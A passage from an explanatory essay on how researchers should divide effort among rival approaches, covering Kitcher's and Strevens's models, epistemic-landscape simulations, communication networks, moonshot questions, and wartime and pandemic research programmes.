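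A researcher who joins the approach more likely to succeed always picks A. If all twenty do this, they get the result in the top row of the table, which is worse than dividing equally. They would do better if half of them wrongly believed that B was the better approach.

### How ambition can spread people out

Kitcher then replaced his truth-seeking chemists with selfish ones, who want only to win the prize for finding the structure. He assumed that if a method succeeds, everyone using it has an equal chance of the prize. A chemist's chance of winning with a method is then the method's chance of success divided by the number of people using it, p(n)/n.

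In the example, suppose that each approach has its own prize. With all twenty people on A, each has a 4.0 per cent chance of winning. Anyone who left to work alone on B would have an 8 per cent chance, so people move to B until 15 are left on A and 5 are on B, when nobody would gain by moving. Someone on A then has a 5.1 per cent chance, which would fall to 4.9 per cent on moving to B, and someone on B has a 5.4 per cent chance, which would fall to 4.9 per cent on moving to A. The community's chance of success is 0.833, almost the best possible.

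The selfish researchers miss the best split because a newcomer to A gets an equal share of any credit but adds only a little to A's chance of success, and that addition is all the community gains. Kitcher found that when a few people are enough to bring each approach near its ceiling, selfish researchers divide roughly in proportion to the ceilings, which would be two to one here.

Kitcher suggested that stubbornness, national loyalty and attachment to one's past work could sometimes, like ambition, produce a useful spread of researchers across approaches.

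### The priority rule

By custom, the credit for a scientific discovery goes to whoever makes it first, and someone using the same method who was a week away from the same result may get nothing. Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, explained this priority rule as a way of spreading researchers over rival projects so that society benefits as much as possible.

*Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor* (Muldoon and Weisberg, 2011) describes two reward schemes that Strevens analysed, the priority rule and one he calls Marge. Under Marge, researchers receive credit according to how much they raise their own project's chance of success. In the example, 12 researchers would work on A and 8 on B, because the twelfth person on A adds 1.4 percentage points to A's chance but would add 1.3 points to B's as its ninth member.

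That split would be right if the benefits of two successes added together, as they might with two drugs that helped different patients. But in what Mayo-Wilson (2013), in teaching notes on Strevens, calls a "winner-confers-all" race, the first success provides all the benefit. Finding a molecule's structure a second time, for example, adds little. Marge then leads too many people to work on B, because it rewards them for raising B's chance of success, which matters only when A fails.

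The priority rule pushes researchers back towards A, since those on B get nothing if A succeeds first. Strevens argued that the resulting split is close to the best one. In the example, how close it is depends on which approach finishes first when both would have worked. Suppose researchers receive credit for what they add, but only if their approach is the first to succeed. The split stays at 12 and 8 if each approach is equally likely to finish first, and becomes 15 and 5 if A always does. The best split, 14 and 6, lies between the two.

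Kitcher's scheme gives everyone on a successful approach the same expected share of the reward, however little they contributed, while Strevens's ties the reward to the contribution and gives nothing to those who come second. Both rely on a tension that Weisberg (2010) describes in *New Approaches to the Division of Cognitive Labor*. The wish for credit draws people to the project most likely to succeed, but also away from projects where they have many rivals.

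### The cost of racing

If only the first to finish gets credit, researchers have a reason to cut corners. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) tested whether they do so in structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. The field suits this test because a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, records when teams were working on the same protein and scores every structure on objective measures of quality, such as the resolution of the experimental data.

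Hill and Stein estimated each protein structure's potential by predicting its citations from what scientists knew about the protein before starting work on it. Structures at the 90th percentile of potential were 4 percentage points, or 60 per cent, more likely to be the subject of a race than those at the 10th. Teams finished the high-potential structures more than two months sooner, and these structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. If quality follows a bell curve, the typical high-potential structure is worse than about three-quarters of the low-potential ones.

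Even if important proteins are harder to study, that doesn't seem to fully explain why quality falls with potential. Adjusting for measures of complexity barely changed the results. Because such measures could miss something, Hill and Stein also looked at structural-genomics groups, which the US government funds to cover a wide variety of proteins. These groups care less about being first, and only about 20 per cent of their structures ever appear in a journal, compared with over 80 per cent of other scientists' structures. If difficulty were the whole explanation, quality should fall just as steeply in these groups, but it fell less. In a survey experiment across several fields, researchers also said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks on a project when the description made it sound more competitive.

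The lost quality was mostly temporary, because later teams solved many of the structures again. That usually takes a new experiment, which costs about $120,000 for a typical protein. Hill and Stein estimate the total cost since 1971 at between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion.

These figures measure the harm done by the priority rule but not the benefit Strevens claims for it. They mostly concern teams racing to solve the same structure, whereas that benefit comes from researchers spreading across different approaches. They also don't put a value on having the results two months earlier. Still, the rule does the most harm to the projects that scientists consider most important, which counts against the view that it is an efficient way to organise research.

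The rule is also milder in practice than in the model, since runners-up lose some credit but keep most of it. Kellogg Insight (2025) reports that in Hill and Stein's work on such races, runners-up received 21 per cent fewer citations than they would have as winners and were nearly 20 per cent less likely to publish in a top journal.

Some journals have tried to soften the rule further. *What institutional reforms will make science more efficient and reliable?* describes "scoop protection" at eLife and the PLoS journals, which lets researchers publish findings identical to ones already in print. This should reduce the pressure to rush, but it may also weaken the incentive to spread out. In the twenty-person example, suppose everyone on a successful approach received full credit, whether or not they were first. Each person on a fully staffed A would then have a 79 per cent chance of credit,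 while someone who left to work alone on B would have only an 8 per cent chance, so nobody would leave. Scoop protection gives runners-up much less than full credit, because their papers still tend to attract fewer readers.

### When concentrating is better

The case for splitting up assumes that the first few people on an approach add the most. Kitcher also considered approaches that make little progress until enough people work on them, then improve quickly and level off. If there are two such approaches and each needs less than half of the workforce to level off, the community can staff both fully. If an approach needs the whole workforce, everyone should join the more promising one.

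If approach B in the example has no chance of success with fewer than twelve people, putting everyone on A is slightly better than splitting the group. Putting twelve on B leaves eight on A, and the chance of at least one success is then 0.790, compared with 0.791 when everyone works on A. If B needs only eleven people, putting nine on A and eleven on B gives 0.805, so splitting is still worthwhile.

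If B needs a minimum of only five people, a split of 15 and 5 is still much better than 20 and 0, and once researchers have divided this way, nobody gains by switching. But if everyone starts on A, nobody has a reason to move first, because a lone worker on B has no chance. Five people who moved together would each raise their chance of the prize from 4.0 to 5.4 per cent. Kitcher therefore saw some value in laboratory directors who can move their whole staff to a new method. A funder could do the same by paying for a complete team at once.

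Breadth is also worth less when the approaches are likely to fail for the same reason. Suppose A and B both depend on an assumption that has an 80 per cent chance of being true. If it is true, A succeeds with probability 1 − 0.8^n and B with half that. If it is false, both fail. Each approach on its own has the same chance as before, but the 14 and 6 split now gives a 0.778 chance of at least one success, and the community does best by putting everyone on A, which gives 0.791. A funder who pays five teams to develop drugs that block the same protein has this problem, because all five drugs will fail if blocking it does nothing for the disease.

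To simplify his algebra, Kitcher assumed the opposite, that at most one of the two methods can succeed. This makes a second approach look very attractive. With ceilings of 0.6 for A and 0.3 for B, twenty researchers and the same rate of improvement, the chance of success is 0.593 if everyone works on A. Putting 12 on A and 8 on B raises it to 0.808, a gain of about 22 percentage points, compared with 4 when the approaches were independent. Kitcher says his conclusions would be qualitatively similar without this assumption. That is true for independent approaches, but not for approaches that depend on a shared assumption. Someone choosing between research portfolios may therefore learn more by asking why each approach might fail than by refining estimates of its chance of success.

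The evidence can also be too one-sided to justify a split. Kitcher worked out a condition for two rival theories, one of which is true, where q₁ is the probability of the favoured theory and q₂ that of its rival. If everyone backs the true theory, the community gains a value of u₁. If everyone backs the false one, it loses the same amount. If people divide, they gain a smaller value, u₂, provided that the true theory manages to overcome its current difficulties, which happens with probability p. Dividing is better when

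p × u₂ > (q₁ − q₂) × u₁

Suppose u₂ is half of u₁. If the evidence favours one theory by 0.51 to 0.49, dividing effort is better as long as p is above 4 per cent. If it favours that theory by 0.9 to 0.1, p would have to exceed 160 per cent, which is impossible, so everyone should work on the better-supported theory. Kitcher notes that placing a high value on immediate action also favours concentration, because dividing effort delays the use of the right theory.

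### What researchers do not know

For credit to produce the right split, researchers need to know how many people are working on each approach and how each approach's chance of success changes with that number. Muldoon and Weisberg doubted that researchers know either. They built a simulation in which 500 scientists, rewarded under the Marge reward scheme, chose between an easier project and a harder one with the same maximum chance of success.

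The simulation placed scientists at random points on a surface, where distance represented how hard it was for two of them to communicate. Each could see colleagues only within a certain radius. When the radius was about 24 units, everyone could see everyone else, and the results matched Strevens's. At 12 units or less, a majority chose the easier project, although the community would have done better with a majority on the harder one. Below 7 units, nobody chose the harder project.

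In the simulation, small communities whose members could all see each other put everyone on the easier project. Scientists who saw only a few colleagues acted as if they belonged to such a community, because they believed there was still a lot to add to the easier project. The result depends on each scientist acting as if unseen colleagues did not exist, which is an extreme assumption, since real scientists know that there are others in their field. Muldoon and Weisberg answer that scientists mostly know people who work on similar things, so their picture of the field is biased, and that few could say how many people work in it. This makes some misjudgement likely, but it doesn't show that it would be as bad as in the simulation.

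Muldoon and Weisberg also let the scientists disagree about how easy each project was, while keeping their average belief correct. The true values were 0.02 for the harder project and 0.03 for the easier one. About 1 per cent of scientists ended up on the wrong project when individual guesses had a standard deviation of 0.005, and 7 per cent did when it was 0.02. Muldoon and Weisberg treat this as evidence that the model is fragile. One could equally call it robust, since at 0.02 the scientists' errors were typically as large as the values they were estimating. A larger difference between the projects raised the share on the wrong project to nearly 12 per cent. Errors that everyone shares would probably do more damage, because they would not cancel out.

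Muldoon and Weisberg's deeper objection is that no project has a true chance of success between zero and one. Phlogiston chemistry was never going to explain burning, so its chance was zero, and a correct theory's chance is one. Any figure in between describes people's confidence, which varies from person to person. Kitcher had replied to a milder version of this objection by arguing that scientists often sense that too many people are using one method or too few are using another, and that the model merely replaces these rough judgements with numbers.

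Evidence from NIH grants suggests that reviewers' judgements of promise are partly right, although reviewers could hardly rank the large middle group of proposals. If experts can't tell which of two serious approaches is better, there is little reason to put everyone on one of them. Where they disagree, they may spread out across approaches without any incentive to do so.

Early luck can still draw researchers to the same approach. Suppose a newcomer in the twenty-person example wants only to be on the team most likely to succeed, and finds nineteen people on B and none on A. With one more person, B's chance would be 0.395 and A's would be 0.16, so the newcomer joins B, the worse approach. *A Unified Model of the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2014) describes a related warning from economists William Brock and Steven Durlauf. Evidence for a theory tends to build up as people work on it, which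 attracts more people, so a community can become locked into an inferior theory that had a head start.

### Many approaches to one goal

All twenty researchers in the example are trying to solve the same problem. A manager with full authority over them would also put 14 on A and 6 on B, and Kitcher begins his analysis by imagining a "philosopher-monarch" who assigns scientists to their work. His model therefore supports trying several approaches to one problem, but does not by itself support undirected research. The best split would be the same whether the molecule was the key to a disease or had no known use. The model also doesn't settle whether funders or scientists should choose the problem.

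The model also doesn't cover how many people should work on the molecule rather than on something else. Kitcher leaves the allocation between fields as a separate question, and the answer depends on how much each problem matters as well as on the chance of solving it.

Kitcher and Strevens also both assume that the rival approaches already exist. *A Unified Model of the Division of Cognitive Labor* points out that scientists have to invent them, which takes time away from developing the old ones. In its simulation, working on a theory becomes more rewarding as more people adopt it, because they can specialise, but less rewarding as past contributions leave less to discover. Scientists crowd into a theory, gradually exhaust it, and then start new ones, and the cycle repeats. Undirected research is one possible source of new approaches. The algal proteins, for example, gave researchers a new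 way to control nerve cells. This reason for undirected research comes from the history of science rather than from the arithmetic of A and B.

Finally, the models fit problems with a clear end point. Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, give the structure of DNA and the synthesis of the cancer drug Taxol as examples. They think most research is different. In synthetic biology, for instance, one group made new chemical letters for DNA, a second built them into a strand, and a third studied the stability of the resulting molecules. No group's success ended the work of the others, and nobody could have listed the available projects at the start. Weisberg and Muldoon therefore simulated communities of researchers who discover the possible projects as they explore.

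## Do simulated research communities find more when they spread out?

Weisberg and Muldoon represent a research topic as a grid of 101 by 101 squares. Each square is one approach, a particular combination of question, instruments, method of analysis and background theory, and neighbouring squares are similar approaches. Every approach has a value, which stands for the importance of what a scientist would learn from it. Most approaches have a value of zero, and the rest form two smooth hills. The scientists start on random zero-value squares and learn an approach's value only when one of them tries it. Philosophers call such a grid an epistemic landscape.

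The value could stand for scientific interest or for lives saved, so these simulations, like Kitcher's model, test breadth and not direction.

### Controls, followers and mavericks

Weisberg and Muldoon compared three types of scientist, all of whom move one square at a time.

Controls ignore everyone else. They move straight ahead while the value rises. When it falls, they step back and pick a new direction at random, and when it stays the same, they have a 2 per cent chance of changing direction.

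Followers look at the eight squares around them and move to one that somebody has already tried and that is worth more than their own. If there is no such square, they move to an untried one, and if none is left, they stop.

Mavericks move to an untried neighbouring square unless their last move lowered the value, in which case they step back and turn in a new direction. Like novelty search, they avoid squares that have already been tried, but their moves also depend on value.

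Ten mavericks found the tops of both hills in 99 of 100 runs, and took 80 rounds on average. Ten controls did so in 95 runs, with a median of 2,553 rounds. Ten followers never found both, and even 200 followers found both in only 12 per cent of runs. Within 200 rounds, 400 mavericks had tried 90 per cent of the valuable approaches, while 400 followers had tried 17 per cent after 1,000 rounds.

Adding ten mavericks to 400 followers raised the share of valuable approaches tried from 17 to 28 per cent. Weisberg and Muldoon concluded that mavericks help followers get unstuck. Since original work probably takes more resources than imitation, they suggested that the best community has many followers and a few mavericks.

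Their own figures give little support to that mix. A hundred mavericks without followers tried 55 per cent of the valuable approaches. Even if a maverick cost four times as much as a follower, the hundred mavericks would cost slightly less than the mixed group and find about twice as much.

### Errors in the program

Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, found that the original controls were suspiciously slow. Ten scientists who wandered at random until they reached a hill, then climbed it, found both peaks in 249 rounds on average, whereas the original controls had needed 6,075.

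The code explained the difference. On level ground, the controls stood still 98 per cent of the time. The followers had a different fault, because they could move to a tried square that was at least as good as their own. A lone follower would take one step, return to the equally good square it had just left, and move between the two for the rest of the run.

Alexander and colleagues corrected both errors and added a strategy of their own, the repulsing swarm, in which scientists swerve away from any colleague who gets too close. With 100 scientists, every strategy found both peaks in every run:

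| Strategy | Average rounds to find both peaks | Valuable approaches tried after 200 rounds (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mavericks | 54 | 37 |
| Followers | 52 | 23 |
| Controls | 42 | 67 |
| Repulsing swarm | 41 | 86 |

The second column of figures is biased in the swarm's favor, because its members keep moving after they reach a peak and the others stop there. Swarm scientists on a hill also have a small chance, at each step, of sensing which way the top is, which no other type can do. The mavericks did worse than in the original study, so the two versions of the maverick strategy may differ too.

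After the correction, followers gained nothing from mavericks. A hundred followers tried 23 per cent of the valuable approaches when they were alone and 21 per cent when 50 mavericks joined them. All of the group's improvement came from the mavericks' discoveries.

This is good evidence against the claim that scientists need to differ in how they choose their work. It is weaker evidence against spreading out, because the members of a repulsing swarm spread out by all following the same rule. The controls do more to weaken the case for having scientists deliberately avoid one another, because they ignored their colleagues and still found the peaks as quickly as the swarm did. Their random starting points had already scattered them enough to find the peaks of smooth hills.

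### Rugged landscapes

In real research, the value of one choice often depends on others, as when a drug works only at a certain dose. Alexander and colleagues modelled this with a row of yes-or-no beliefs. Each belief contributes to a scientist's score by an amount that also depends on K neighbouring beliefs. With K = 2, changing the fifth belief might help one scientist and harm a colleague who disagrees about the fourth or the sixth. If the score is pictured as height, the landscape is rugged. On a smooth hill every step upwards leads towards the top, but here there are many low peaks from which any single change lowers the score.

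The simulations compared scientists who worked alone with groups in which everyone adopted any improvement that one member found. When similar sets of beliefs had unrelated scores, sharing made almost no difference. With 96 beliefs and K = 16, both kinds of scientist averaged 0.66 out of a possible 1. When similar sets of beliefs had similar scores, sharing cut the average search from 989 rounds to 215.

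The philosopher Wu simulated groups on rugged landscapes and found that they did better when members copied any solution better than their own, instead of always copying the best one they could see. Always copying the best can trap the whole group on a low peak, while the looser rule keeps several solutions in use for a time, but only if members do not copy too often.

### Larger moves and less duplication

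Thoma (2015), in *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, also thought that the original model was flawed, but concluded that a mixture of strategies does help once the model is more realistic. Followers in the original model spent much of their time repeating other people's work, which earned them nothing, so it was hard to see why anyone would choose to follow. Scientists in that model also couldn't see or move beyond the next square. If a round lasts two months, they would be unaware of work that they could do themselves after four more months of research.

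Thoma therefore gave scientists a wider range and replaced the followers with "extractors", whose work is similar but not identical to other people's. An extractor moves to the untried square nearest to the best discovery another scientist has made within range. An "explorer" moves to the untried square farthest from those that others have tried, and in unexplored areas it climbs hills as controls do.

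An earlier draft, *Explorers, Extractors, and the Benefits of Diversity in Science* (Thoma, 2013), gives detailed results for groups of 40. When scientists could see and move ten squares, a group with 40 per cent explorers found 42 per cent of the landscape's total value in 50 rounds. Extractors alone found 25 per cent and explorers alone found 20 per cent. The explorers reached the hills first, and the extractors then worked through the surrounding squares. When scientists could move only to a neighbouring square, explorers alone found 15 per cent in 50 rounds and an equal mix found 8 per cent. Extractors often could not reach the hills, partly because the explorers' trails blocked their way.

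Groups found less when the range was wider still. When scientists could move anywhere on the grid, the extractors crowded around the higher hill and neglected the other. After 300 rounds even the best mix had found only 79 per cent of the value, while mixed groups with a range of ten squares had found nearly all of it.

At that range, an extractor's average move was worth more than four times an explorer's. Scientists who cared only about the value of their own discoveries would therefore avoid exploring, even though the group needs some people to do it. Thoma suggests that prestige and grants for novel work may make up the difference, much as Strevens thought that the priority rule spreads researchers across rival projects.

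However, Thoma kept the two smooth hills, so the benefit of mixing might not carry over to rugged landscapes. Jumping ten squares was also no harder than moving one. If such a jump required years of retraining for real scientists, the one-square version would be more realistic, and in that version mixed groups fell behind early on.

### When sharing less helps

In all these simulations, a scientist who tries an approach learns its true value. Real experiments can mislead, and Zollman (2007) modelled this in *The communication structure of epistemic communities*. Scientists in the model choose repeatedly between two options, such as an old treatment and a new one. Each scientist tests the option that currently looks better, sees the results of the colleagues they are in contact with, and adjusts their opinion. If misleading results convince everyone that the new treatment is worse, nobody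 tests it again, and the community never discovers its mistake. Zollman found that communities whose members saw less of one another's results could be more reliable, but took longer to agree.

Suppose, as a simplified example, that doctors know the old treatment cures 50 per cent of patients, while the new one, unknown to them, cures 60 per cent. Ten doctors each try the new treatment on ten patients and give it up if fewer than half recover. A doctor who sees only their own results has a 17 per cent chance of giving up, and the chance that all ten do so is less than one in ten million. If they pool their results from all 100 patients, the chance of a misleading result falls to 1.7 per cent, but when it happens they all give up. Pooling therefore makes each doctor much less likely to be wrong, but far more likely that nobody will be left testing the better treatment.

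The doctors who gave up still need to hear from the others eventually. Zollman wrote in 2010, as quoted in Concept Cartography's *transient diversity*, that variety should last long enough to stop people discarding theories too quickly, but not so long that it prevents agreement. Scientists can maintain variety by sharing less or by starting with strong opinions. In the simulations, doing both was worse than doing either alone, because disagreement then lasted too long. Kitcher's stubborn scientists may therefore be useful mainly in fields where results spread quickly.

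Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor varied the settings of Zollman's model (*In Epistemic Networks Is Less Really More?*, 2017) and found that sharing less helps only in a small part of the range they tested. The problem has to be hard, with few scientists, little data and two options that are almost equally good. In the doctors' example, if the new treatment cured 70 per cent of patients, the chance that the pooled results would mislead everyone would be only about one in 100,000, so keeping the results separate would help little. They concluded that cutting communication is generally poor advice for real scientists.

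Stafford's *When less (communication) is more (collective intelligence)* describes an experiment in which groups of human volunteers worked on a problem over several rounds. Those who could always see one another's answers explored too little, although everyone benefited when one of them found a good solution. Seeing the others' answers only every third round seemed to be a good compromise, because people explored by themselves in between and still copied good solutions.

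### When a distant question is worth asking

The grid models count the value of each discovery separately, but answering one question can also help people guess the answers to related ones. In *A Quest for Knowledge*, Carnehl and Schneider (2025) built an economic model of this effect to find out how far from existing knowledge researchers should go.

In their model, questions lie along a line, and similar questions tend to have similar answers. Uncertainty about an answer, measured by its variance, grows with distance from known answers. At a distance d beyond the last known answer, the variance is d. Between two known answers that are X apart, it is d(X − d)/X, which is lower because evidence lies on both sides. People act on a guess only if its variance v is below a threshold q, and such a guess is worth 1 − v/q.

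A discovery is worth the total improvement it makes to everyone's guesses. For a question up to 4q beyond the last known answer, this comes to

V = d − d²/(6q)

The value is highest at d = 3q, where it equals 1.5q. Answering a closer question adds too little new knowledge, while answering a more distant one leaves poor guesses in the gap between it and what is already known. The fuller formula for longer distances gives a question 6q away a value of only about 1.15q.

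The distant answer also lets another researcher answer the question halfway across the gap. That second answer adds about 1.85q, bringing the total to 3q. Two ordinary steps of length 3q would have produced the same total, with more of the benefit coming early. *A Simplified Quest for Knowledge* (Gans, 2026) analyzes a version in which research costs nothing and always succeeds, and shows that an ideal planner would never choose a distant question and then fill in the gap.

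The argument for distant questions therefore depends on research being costly and likely to fail. Carnehl and Schneider assume that an answer is harder to find when people are less certain about it. The variance halfway across a gap of 6q is 1.5q, half of what a researcher faces on an ordinary step of 3q, so someone filling the gap is more likely to succeed than someone pushing beyond the last known answer. Researchers who bear the cost of their work also take shorter steps than is best for society.

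Carnehl and Schneider found that a patient funder should pay for a question far from existing knowledge when research costs are moderate. If costs are very high, the next researcher will probably fail anyway. If the question is too distant, the answers on either side of the gap won't help much with the questions in between. They call these distant questions "moonshots", although in their model a moonshot need not be expensive or have a practical goal.

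The model may overstate the value of moonshots because it assumes that researchers ignore earlier failures. Once one researcher fails at an ordinary step, everyone afterwards makes the same attempt and fails too, so anything that reduces the risk of that first failure is extremely valuable. Carnehl and Schneider argue that past failures can be hard to discover when a field has many possible directions, but scientists do sometimes hear about failures and try something else. The model also gives every question the same importance, so funders can't use it to judge whether money is better spent on a distant question or on a disease that kills a million people a year.

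### The assumptions behind the answer

Spreading out helps most on rugged landscapes, where a group that copies its best member can get stuck on a low peak. On smooth landscapes, scientists who ignore each other may scatter enough by chance. Alexander and colleagues point out that nobody knows the shape of a real field's landscape, and they doubt such models can settle how scientists should divide their work.

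How hard it is to change approach also matters, but the grid models leave it out. If changing is hard, a field may need to start with people working on different approaches, because they will not be able to spread out later. It would also be harder for others to follow up explorers' discoveries, and that follow-up is what made explorers useful in Thoma's simulations.

Sharing results speeds up the search when what works for one scientist is likely to work for another, but it does harm when early results are misleading and everyone reacts to them the same way. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that sparse networks, reluctance to change and even copying errors can all help a group because each keeps its members exploring different solutions before they agree on one. *How should we promote transient diversity in science?*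 warns that these mechanisms can also delay agreement on a theory that is already successful.

A community with little time may therefore do better to share everything and accept a greater risk of settling on the wrong answer. A funder in a hurry also has less reason to pay for a distant question, since much of its value arrives only after someone fills the gap. But staying close together is not always faster. In Thoma's one-square simulations, explorers alone had found 67 per cent of the value after 150 rounds, while an equal mix had found 60 per cent. The mix overtook them only when about nine-tenths of the value had been found.

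## What happens when effort is concentrated on one problem?

A government that wants a weapon or a vaccine has to find people and persuade them to leave their current work, whereas a simulated scientist can switch problems in one step and without penalty. The United States has tried to redirect researchers on a large scale several times, notably in the Second World War, in the War on Cancer that began in 1971, and in the search for a COVID-19 vaccine. These programmes differed in how clear the goal was, how much of the basic science was already known, and how many approaches they pursued at once.

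### The wartime research office

On 14 June 1940, the day Paris fell to Germany, Vannevar Bush and a few colleagues warned President Roosevelt that the United States was "unprepared to fight a modern war". Later that month Roosevelt set up a committee under Bush to put civilian scientists to work on weapons. In 1941 it became part of a larger agency, the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which also covered medicine. The effort grew from eight people to nearly 1,500 and spent $536 million through more than 2,500 contracts, according to *Crisis Innovation Policy from World War II to COVID-19* (Gross and Sampat, 2021).

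OSRD took its priorities from the military and favoured contractors who promised the best results in the shortest time. It mostly had to rely on existing basic science. James Conant, Bush's deputy, wrote that during the war "further advances in pure science for the most part were suspended".

OSRD's work was clearly directed, but it was spread across many problems. Radar, its largest programme, took only about a quarter of the money that the weapons side committed from 1943 onwards. *Crisis Innovation* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) describes the office as "many moonshots pursued all at once". People who call for a new Manhattan Project usually have only the atomic bomb in mind, but *Calls for new Manhattan Projects overlook crucial aspects of the World War II crisis innovation model* (Gross and Sampat, 2023) argues that OSRD as a whole is a better guide to some present-day problems.

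Its best-known programmes had different starting points and different results:

| Programme | Starting point | Approach | Result during the war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar | Britain shared the cavity magnetron, a powerful source of microwaves, in 1940 | One large laboratory at MIT | Widely used in combat |
| Atomic bomb | Physicists had discovered nuclear fission in 1938–39 | Five rival ways to make the explosive material | Two types of bomb in 1945 |
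| Penicillin | The drug worked but was very scarce | Growing it from mould, and chemical synthesis | Mass production from mould; synthesis failed |
| Malaria | A drug existed, but doctors wanted a better one | Tests of thousands of compounds | Chloroquine, which came too late for the war |

Bush and others originally thought synthesis was the best way to make large amounts of penicillin. If they had funded only that route, the programme would have failed. The malaria programme had a clear goal and searched very widely, yet it missed its deadline. Both disappointments had some value later. Chloroquine was a real advance, and historians have argued that the work on synthesis helped prepare the way for the synthetic penicillins of the 1950s.

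### Five routes to a bomb

Natural uranium consists almost entirely of uranium-238, which can't be used to make a bomb. The bomb's designers needed either the rare uranium-235 or plutonium, which a reactor can make from uranium. By late 1941 the main obstacle was producing enough of either.

OSRD pursued five methods. A group at Berkeley separated uranium-235 with electromagnets. Researchers at Columbia tried two other ways of separating it, by passing uranium gas through porous barriers and by spinning it in centrifuges. A group in Chicago worked on making plutonium in two kinds of reactor, one using graphite to slow the neutrons and the other using heavy water. In early 1942 OSRD began planning pilot plants for all five methods. About a year later the centrifuges and the heavy-water reactor had been dropped, and the other three methods were still being pursued. If someone had picked one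 method at random in 1942, the chance of it failing would have been 40 per cent; if they had picked two, the chance of both failing would have been 10 per cent. The Hiroshima bomb used separated uranium, and the Nagasaki bomb used plutonium.

The economist Richard Nelson explained the logic of such programmes in a 1961 paper on parallel research and development. Early estimates of a design's cost and performance are usually poor, but they improve quickly once building starts. The early stages also cost much less than the later ones. A programme can therefore do better by starting several designs, learning from the first results, and finishing only the best.

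Suppose several designs would all work and each is expected to cost $1 billion to finish. The true costs vary independently around that figure, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of $200 million. An early trial costs $30 million per design and reveals its true cost, so a manager can try several designs and finish only the cheapest. Finishing will cost $1 billion on average if the manager tries one design, $887 million with two, $831 million with three, $794 million with four and $767 million with five. The fourth trial saves $37 million, which is more than it costs, but the fifth saves only $27 million, so the manager should try four designs. If each trial cost $60 million, two would be enough. If trials cost $30 million but the standard deviation were $400 million, it would be worth trying seven.

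In Kitcher's model, a second approach guards against total failure and makes better use of people who would add little to the first. Nelson's argument holds even if every approach is certain to succeed, because the manager gains by choosing among them after learning more. His argument gives a funder with a fixed goal a reason to fund several approaches, and it is strongest when forecasts are poor and early trials are cheap.

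The bomb project only partly fitted this pattern. OSRD's contracts for fission research came to about $18 million, far less than the Manhattan Project's total cost of about $2 billion. But the organisers feared that Germany would build a bomb first, and they started work on huge production plants before they had learned much from the pilot plants. They risked wasting a great deal of money to save time. That can be sensible when a few months matter enormously, but it would be a bad way to run a programme whose results could wait.

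### A war on a disease

The War on Cancer grew out of impatience with how the NIH chose its research. Since the 1950s, several of its institutes had used contracts to pursue specific goals, such as finding chemotherapy drugs. A 1965 review judged the quality of this work "considerably more variable" than that of projects scientists proposed themselves. The campaigner Mary Lasker and her allies thought the NIH needed more direction. Sampat recounts that they were so frustrated with ordinary peer review that they tried to take the National Cancer Institute out of the NIH. The National Cancer Act, which President Nixon signed in December 1971, kept the institute in the NIH but gave it more money and independence.

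The war on cancer had a less clear goal than the slogan suggested, because cancer is a large family of diseases and no single result could have ended them all. The basic science was also less advanced than it had been for the bomb. In 1971 biologists did not yet know that normal cells carry genes that can turn them cancerous, which was discovered in 1976. Researchers were already trying many kinds of drugs and looking for viruses that might cause tumours, so they did not lack approaches.

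Adjusted for age, the American death rate from cancer kept rising until 1991 and has since fallen by about a third. The War on Cancer would therefore have looked like a failure after ten or even twenty years, but might look like a success today. Neither judgement is reliable, because nobody knows how much of the fall in smoking, the earlier detection of some cancers and the improvement in treatments would have happened without the 1971 act. Sampat lists the programme among the large targeted ones that researchers have hardly examined.

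A 1955 review of the NIH had predicted this kind of difficulty, arguing that a new weapon can come "by plan and design", while progress against a disease may depend on an accidental discovery by someone working alone. The history of cancer research is at least consistent with that view, but the COVID-19 vaccines are a strong counterexample.

### Vaccines within a year

On 9 February 2020 Peter Navarro, an economic adviser at the White House, called for a "Manhattan Project" to develop a vaccine, with "multiple shots on goal". The government's programme, Operation Warp Speed, began that spring and aimed to deliver hundreds of millions of doses by the end of the year. An editorial in the *New York Times* had warned in April that no vaccine had ever been developed in less than four years.

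Warp Speed supported eight vaccines and publicly named six. Moderna and Pfizer–BioNTech used messenger RNA (mRNA), which carries instructions for making a protein. AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson used a harmless virus to deliver similar instructions, while Novavax and Sanofi–GSK made the protein itself. If one of these technologies had failed, the others might still have worked. But all six vaccines trained the immune system to recognise the same part of the virus, the spike protein, so they would probably all have failed if that had been the wrong target.

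The programme also paid manufacturers to produce doses before the trials had finished. Regulators authorised the first vaccine in December 2020, and by the following spring Americans were receiving three different vaccines. Warp Speed delivered some months later than planned, but still beat the previous record for developing a vaccine by about three years.

By April 2021 the main agency behind the programme had signed COVID-19 contracts worth $26.5 billion, about three-quarters of it for vaccines. Gross and Sampat cite an estimate that the pandemic would cost the United States $16 trillion in lost output and damaged health by the end of 2021. The contracts equal about a sixth of 1 per cent of that sum. If they reduced the losses by at least that fraction, they paid for themselves, even counting the money spent on candidates that failed.

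Warp Speed deserves only part of the credit. Pfizer and BioNTech, whose vaccine was the first authorised in the United States, accepted a large advance order but no American money for development. China and Russia developed vaccines separately. The programme's contribution is its effect on how soon vaccines arrived and how many doses there were, which is harder to measure than the number of successful vaccines.

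The concentration on vaccines also left gaps. Gross and Sampat point out that nobody had the job of listing other urgent questions, such as how to design masks or when schools could safely reopen, and assigning people to answer them. Many teams ran separate trials of one drug, hydroxychloroquine, and competed for the same patients. During World War II, OSRD's medical committee had prevented some similar duplication by deciding which investigators would get patients and scarce penicillin.

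### Using old knowledge and creating new

Bush argued after World War II that the war's technical successes had mostly drawn on basic knowledge that existed before it. If he was right, a country that keeps concentrating on urgent problems will eventually run out of ideas to apply. Gross (2021) makes a similar observation about World War II and COVID-19, and gives radar, penicillin and mRNA as examples of earlier knowledge put to use.

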